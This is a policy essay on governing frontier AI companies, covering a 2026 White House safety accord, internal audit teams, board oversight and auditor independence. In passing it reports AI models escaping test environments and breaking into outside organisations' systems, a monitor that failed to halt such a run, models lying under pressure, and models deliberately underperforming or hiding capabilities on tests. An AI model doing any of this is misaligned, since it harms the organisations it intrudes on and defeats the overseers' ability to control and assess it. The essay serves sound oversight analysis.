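Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued in a September letter to the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Recent events strongly support their argument. Google removed the names of its safety councils from its framework, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. Both companies could do this because they had written the rules themselves, whereas a chief executive cannot revise a law. A law also applies to competitors, so a careful company need not worry that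 its safety officer is making it fall behind them.

When US law forced banks to appoint risk officers and committees, researchers found no sign that the banks became safer. A developer could similarly comply with Commitment 8 in name only by giving an agreeable executive a new title. It would not need to write much, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers model text based mainly on the EU code, including a section on who is responsible for risks. The draft is useful to a small company that wants to assign responsibility properly, but a company with no such intention could also quickly copy that section.

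Paperwork can also get in the way of safety work. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the code's detailed guidelines may conflict with companies' existing processes. For example, a developer whose best safety researchers work in its research department might create a separate monitoring office that knows less and mostly edits their reports. The code allows other arrangements, but a company's lawyers will see the one that guarantees a presumption of compliance as the safest.

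A rule is less likely to produce only paperwork if it changes what somebody can do and a regulator can easily check compliance. The EU's separation rule does fairly well by this standard, since the AI Office can see from a list of executives and their duties whether the person monitoring risk also runs research. China's requirement for outside members is similarly easy to check. A promise to promote a healthy risk culture is much harder to verify, and a company can satisfy a duty to describe its governance without improving it.

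Even a small regulator could learn a lot from a few specific questions. The AI Office could ask each developer for the date and content of the monitoring executive's advice on every major launch in the past year, along with the final decision. If an executive had objected to none of 12 launches, the models might have been safe or the executive might have been too timid, and a private interview could help establish which. If the chief executive had overruled any objections, the AI Office would know to test those models first.

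These rules do little to relieve the pressure on the person who has to object. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI companies "feel powerless to control the pace of change". Requiring a safety officer will not help them much if the chief executive can still dismiss that officer. Lawmakers could require the board's consent for such a dismissal, as the FTC order does for Meta's privacy officers. This would add very little paperwork, because the board would have to vote only if the company tried to dismiss its safety officer.

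## The 2026 White House accord and the case for internal audit

In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on how they would check their own AI models. Each promised to put safety controls on its models, have a team of employees check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors hear from everyone involved. The employee team resembles internal audit, which researchers had been urging AI developers to adopt since 2023.

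Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, are not among them. The document's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

### What the six companies promised

The accord is about a page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. During training and after release, companies must monitor what their models can do, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They must also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

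That last promise responds to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

Each company must then "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team, the outside auditor and the people who run the controls.

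Suppose a company's engineers operate a monitor that should shut down a training run if an agent tries to leave its test environment. The internal team stages an escape and finds that an alarm sounds but the run continues. The outside auditor checks whether the staged escape was realistic and whether the engineers have since repaired the monitor. If they haven't, the directors can ask the chief executive why. OpenAI reportedly had a similar failure in 2026, when a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alarm. A staged escape could have revealed the weakness beforehand.

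Chief executives signed for five of the companies. Greg Brockman, the president, signed for OpenAI, although its rules give release decisions to Sam Altman, who was speaking at the company's developer conference that day.

### How the accord fits the three lines model

The accord's controls cover the first two lines of the three lines model. Researchers and engineers build the safeguards, and safety staff monitor the test results and set the limits. The accord doesn't require a company to separate these two groups, so a research executive could oversee both.

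The internal team's place in the three lines model is less clear. The accord has the board committee hear from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is supposed to be internal audit, the third line. But the team must also ensure that problems get fixed, which is management's responsibility in the model. Auditors who design a repair will later have to judge their own work. They can avoid this by telling the engineers what failed, letting the engineers fix it, and testing the result.

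The outside auditor is separate from all three lines, and the board committee sits above them. Like internal auditors in the model, the internal team can report to directors, but the accord does not specify who can hire or dismiss the team's leader or set their pay. If the chief executive has all of these powers, the leader may hesitate to write a report that embarrasses the chief executive.

A White House statement in December made the team's job less clear. It described a team formed "to monitor model safety", which a company's safety staff already do. OpenAI, for example, could name Saachi Jain's safety systems group as its internal team without anyone new checking that group's work.

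### Firm dates and one aim

The September text contained no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

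The companies agreed to those four steps without qualification, but the board committee review is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance. A company that missed that date would not be breaking a commitment. The accord is voluntary, so even the firm dates depend on the companies' willingness to keep them.

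Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on New Year's Eve and receive its first report two years later.

The order of the deadlines is also slightly awkward because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. The auditors could help write the standards in January, but they would then have a stake in finding the standards good enough.

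### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already had

OpenAI needed to change the least. Its Safety and Security Committee is already made up of directors and can halt a release, and in November the company announced that four outside organisations would examine its models from inside the company. Anthropic had outside reviews and a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a board committee. It would have to form one without Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are directors but also run the company.

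Google's AGI Futures Council includes directors of its parent company, Alphabet, but also senior managers, so it is not independent in the sense the accord seems to intend. Meta has an independent committee and an outside assessor, but both deal with privacy, so Meta would have to extend their work to dangerous models or appoint others.

### Nvidia

Nvidia earns most of its money from the chips that other companies use to train AI, but it also develops its own models and lets anyone download many of them. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and run it where Nvidia cannot see it. This makes the accord's promise to monitor models during deployment hard for Nvidia to keep, so most of the useful checking has to happen before release.

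Under Nvidia's 2025 frontier safety framework, a product's risk is assessed by the model's abilities, its intended use and how far it can act without a person. The framework gives separate risk management teams authority to intervene in development schedules and launch decisions. This goes beyond consultation, but the framework does not make clear whether the teams can stop a launch or who could overrule them, though presumably Jensen Huang, the chief executive, could.

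As a large listed company, Nvidia already has an audit committee of independent directors and a team of internal auditors. Such teams spend much of their time on financial controls, for example checking that sales are recorded in the right quarter. Checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires different skills, but the team already has a reporting line outside management, which Nvidia would otherwise have to create. Nvidia's car business also has experience with outside inspectors, who certify its chips and software against automotive safety standards, so its engineers are used to showing outsiders the evidence for their claims.

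The accord covers models, not chips, so it would give Nvidia's auditors no reason to examine whether a customer was using its hardware dangerously. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to Mascellino. Nvidia sells chips to other signatories and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It would lose business if a strict standard slowed these companies' training, so its board committee has reason to ask what position its managers take at those meetings.

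### xAI and SpaceX

xAI signed the accord in September, but the December list names SpaceX. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026, so the independent committee will presumably consist of SpaceX directors.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI provided for "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This helps prevent two teams from each leaving a danger to the other. But risk owners are part of the first line, and the framework did not give them a veto or name an independent executive to check their work. By signing the safety chapter of the EU's code, xAI also accepted Commitment 8, under which a senior executive outside research and product development would normally monitor the risks. If xAI has appointed such an executive, they would be the obvious person to handle the internal team's findings.

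The same framework shows how much an audit's value depends on the standard it applies. xAI was willing to release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. An auditor checking only whether xAI followed its rules would have to pass a model that lied in 49% of cases. The minimum standards due in January could have the same weakness, because each company writes its own.

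An incident at xAI in May 2025 was closer to the problems auditors ordinarily handle. The company's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing the required review, and promised that employees would no longer be able to do this. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a different software change. An internal auditor could have spent June looking for any way to change Grok's behaviour without approval, and might have found that xAI had blocked only one.

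If Devin Kim's account of his dismissal from xAI is right, an internal team that reported to directors would have given him somewhere else to take his safety findings, and the company could not have kept them from the board just by cancelling his presentation.

Federal Aviation Administration rules already require launch companies such as SpaceX to designate a safety official for each rocket launch, with direct access to the mission director and authority to examine every part of the operation. The mission director gives the final approval to proceed but must first make sure that the safety official's concerns have been addressed. SpaceX could copy this arrangement for Grok within weeks, which would make clear who can object to a new model, who makes the decision and what that person must do about an objection.

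The board committee is likely to be the weak part of SpaceX's arrangement. Musk is the chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who are supposed to oversee him. The accord has no provision like the two-thirds vote that helps protect Meta's privacy directors.

### Why AI developers might need internal audit

Schuett, who had earlier applied the three lines model to AI companies, argued in a 2023 paper that frontier developers need an internal audit team. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and a developer may struggle to prevent harm once the model is in use. The company's precautions therefore need to work in practice, and the people who designed them are not the best judges of whether they do. Internal auditors could find precautions that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints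 from staff.

On the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times published a report that illustrates all three benefits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing. The tests went ahead without suitable security checks, and staff concerns did not change this. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

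An internal auditor could have checked whether the security of the tests met OpenAI's own rules, and a worried employee could have gone to the auditor instead of the executives who wanted to hurry. The directors might still have let the testing continue, but they would have had to make that decision themselves, knowing about the warning.

Schuett also acknowledged drawbacks. Audits slow down other work, because engineers have to find documents and answer questions. Senior managers may gain influence over the auditors. And auditors who don't understand the technology may miss a bad practice, leaving the board more confident than it should be.

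He thought developers should adopt internal audit anyway, as an obvious first step that other industries took long ago. The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because banks had internal auditors before the 2008 crisis and many still failed. But it does show that a company can have such a team and keep operating.

### Choosing the auditors and what they may see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, published in December 2025, examines the choices a company faces when it sets up an internal audit team. The company must decide who will do the work, what information they may see, how often they will audit, and how the chief audit executive, who leads the team, will work with outside firms.

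A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know where to find the records and which managers give vague answers, and they are available on the day something goes wrong. But few people can tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, and most of them already work in AI research. If a company moves its best safety researchers into audit, they may end up checking tests they designed. Professional standards for internal auditors presume that people are not objective about work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. At a company that releases a new model every few months, the tests a researcher knows may be out of date after a year's wait.

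An outside firm can supply a biologist for three weeks and a network specialist the month after. Because it works for several clients, it can notice when one has much weaker controls than the others, though it must keep each client's secrets. However, its staff need time to learn how the company works, and wanting its contract renewed may make the firm less critical.

A small permanent team that hires specialists as needed seems the best compromise for a large developer. The permanent staff can follow up on old findings, which a visiting specialist rarely does. A company with 50 employees might reasonably hire a firm to do the whole job, as long as a director chooses the firm.

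Access is harder to settle, because each additional person who can read a secret might leak it or have their computer hacked. Auditors need to see the complete test results, the logs, the warnings that staff sent and managers' reasons for rejecting them, but they seldom need a copy of a model. A company can let auditors read the most sensitive material in a secure room and keep a record of what they opened.

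If auditors must ask the product team for each document, the team can tell what the auditors are looking for and may answer only the exact question. A safer arrangement gives auditors standing access to the records and requires a senior manager to justify any refusal in writing to the board committee. Auditors could also check what a company removes from published outside reviews to protect its secrets. Readers of METR's redacted review of Anthropic, for example, could not judge whether the company had removed too much. An internal auditor could read both versions and tell the directors whether it had.

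### How often to audit

Frequent audits find faults sooner but take more time. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic discovered in its classifiers gives an idea of the difference. If a classifier is equally likely to fail at any time and an audit always detects the failure, a fault will go undetected for an average of six months with yearly audits and a month and a half with quarterly ones.

Real audits sometimes miss faults. If each one has a 70% chance of detecting the fault, the average delay before detection rises to about 11 months with yearly audits and just under 3 months with quarterly ones. The company can shorten the delay by auditing more often or by auditing better, and a test that the engineers can't predict may help more than a second audit.

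Some checks should run automatically, without waiting for an auditor. For example, a program can send a forbidden request through a classifier every hour and raise an alarm if it gets an answer. The auditor then checks whether the alarm works, who receives it and what that person did last time. Matters that change more slowly, such as whether the head of safety has enough staff, may need attention only once a year.

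A fixed audit calendar also suits AI development poorly, because a company might finish its yearly audit in March and begin training a much more capable model in April. Auditors could instead schedule some audits around events, such as before a large training run, after a serious incident or when the company changes its safety rules. They would probably have to drop less urgent work to make time, and the board committee should know what they dropped.

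### Working with an outside auditor

The accord requires both internal and outside scrutiny, so the chief audit executive has to divide the work between the internal team and the outside firm. If they plan separately, both may test the cyberattack safeguards while neither checks whether staff can report a problem safely. If they share everything, the outside firm may save money by reviewing the internal team's test paperwork instead of running its own tests. Suppose each would miss a particular fault 30% of the time. Both would miss it 9% of the time if they tested independently, but 30% of the time if the firm accepted the internal result.

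It would be sensible for the internal team and the firm to agree on the list of subjects but test the most dangerous ones separately. The firm should also audit the internal team, since nobody else is likely to.

The board committee should choose the outside firm and approve its contract. The accord calls only for companies to "partner with" an auditor and does not specify who chooses it. A chief executive could pick a lenient firm and limit the audit to subjects where the company does well. Meta's managers cannot do this with their privacy assessor.

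### Criticisms of the accord

The most common complaint is that nobody can enforce the accord. Duball reported that the administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI but left out the FTC, which can act against companies that mislead their customers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the danger.

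Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The January standards support his objection. A company that promises little can easily pass an audit, much as a developer can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing modest rules and following them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord also does not define who may audit, what makes auditors independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, assess them a month later and issue a favourable report. It could also accept a contract that left out the worst risks, and customers might take its report as approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

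Desai leads Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, as her article discloses. Other commentators also have something to gain. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting good ones. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, encourage directors to oversee AI more actively. They work for EY, which could sell those directors advice and audits and has long audited the accounts of Alphabet and Meta.

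Strict accreditation rules would bring these firms business and could keep out small research groups that know more about dangerous models. Desai's objection still holds, since a firm that grades its own advice has a conflict of interest no matter who points it out. But the people who write the qualifications should include some who don't sell audits.

Even a well-qualified auditor may lack reliable tests. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors know how to check whether a manager signed a form, but they are much less sure how to establish that a model isn't hiding what it can do. A clean report on the paperwork may therefore create false confidence that the model has no hidden capabilities.

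For a safety officer, the accord's most important omission is the power to stop a release. The accord requires companies to fix the problems that auditors find, but does not require them to do so before launch. Under Desai's reading, the developer decides whether a finding calls for more tests, a repair or restrictions on a release. The internal team could therefore report that a safeguard had failed, and the chief executive could launch the next day and promise to repair it later. The board committee might object, but the accord gives it no veto either.

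In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) took a more favourable view. He called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The case for a voluntary accord

The administration's defence is partly that outsiders can't do the job. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"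 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Complexity is a good reason to rely on internal auditors, who have more inside access than any government inspector, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide what they examine. The FAA still has its own inspectors at Boeing, even though aircraft are complex too.

The companies mostly defended the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing we will ever do". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the most advanced development, signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

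Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. The companies should have internal teams and outside auditors within about three months of signing, while Congress has spent years failing to agree on a law. A voluntary arrangement is also easier to correct than a law. If quarterly audits turn out to waste time, the companies can change them at their next meeting.

The administration can also apply pressure without a formal penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies that want government contracts and early warning of new rules have reason to listen. But this pressure depends on what officials care about at the time, and a company can't tell in advance how serious a failure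 has to be to draw a response.

The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Legislators would then probably start from whatever the companies had already written, including the standards due in January. A company that expects this has reason to write rules it could accept permanently, and to leave out any power to stop a launch if it would not want a court to enforce that power.
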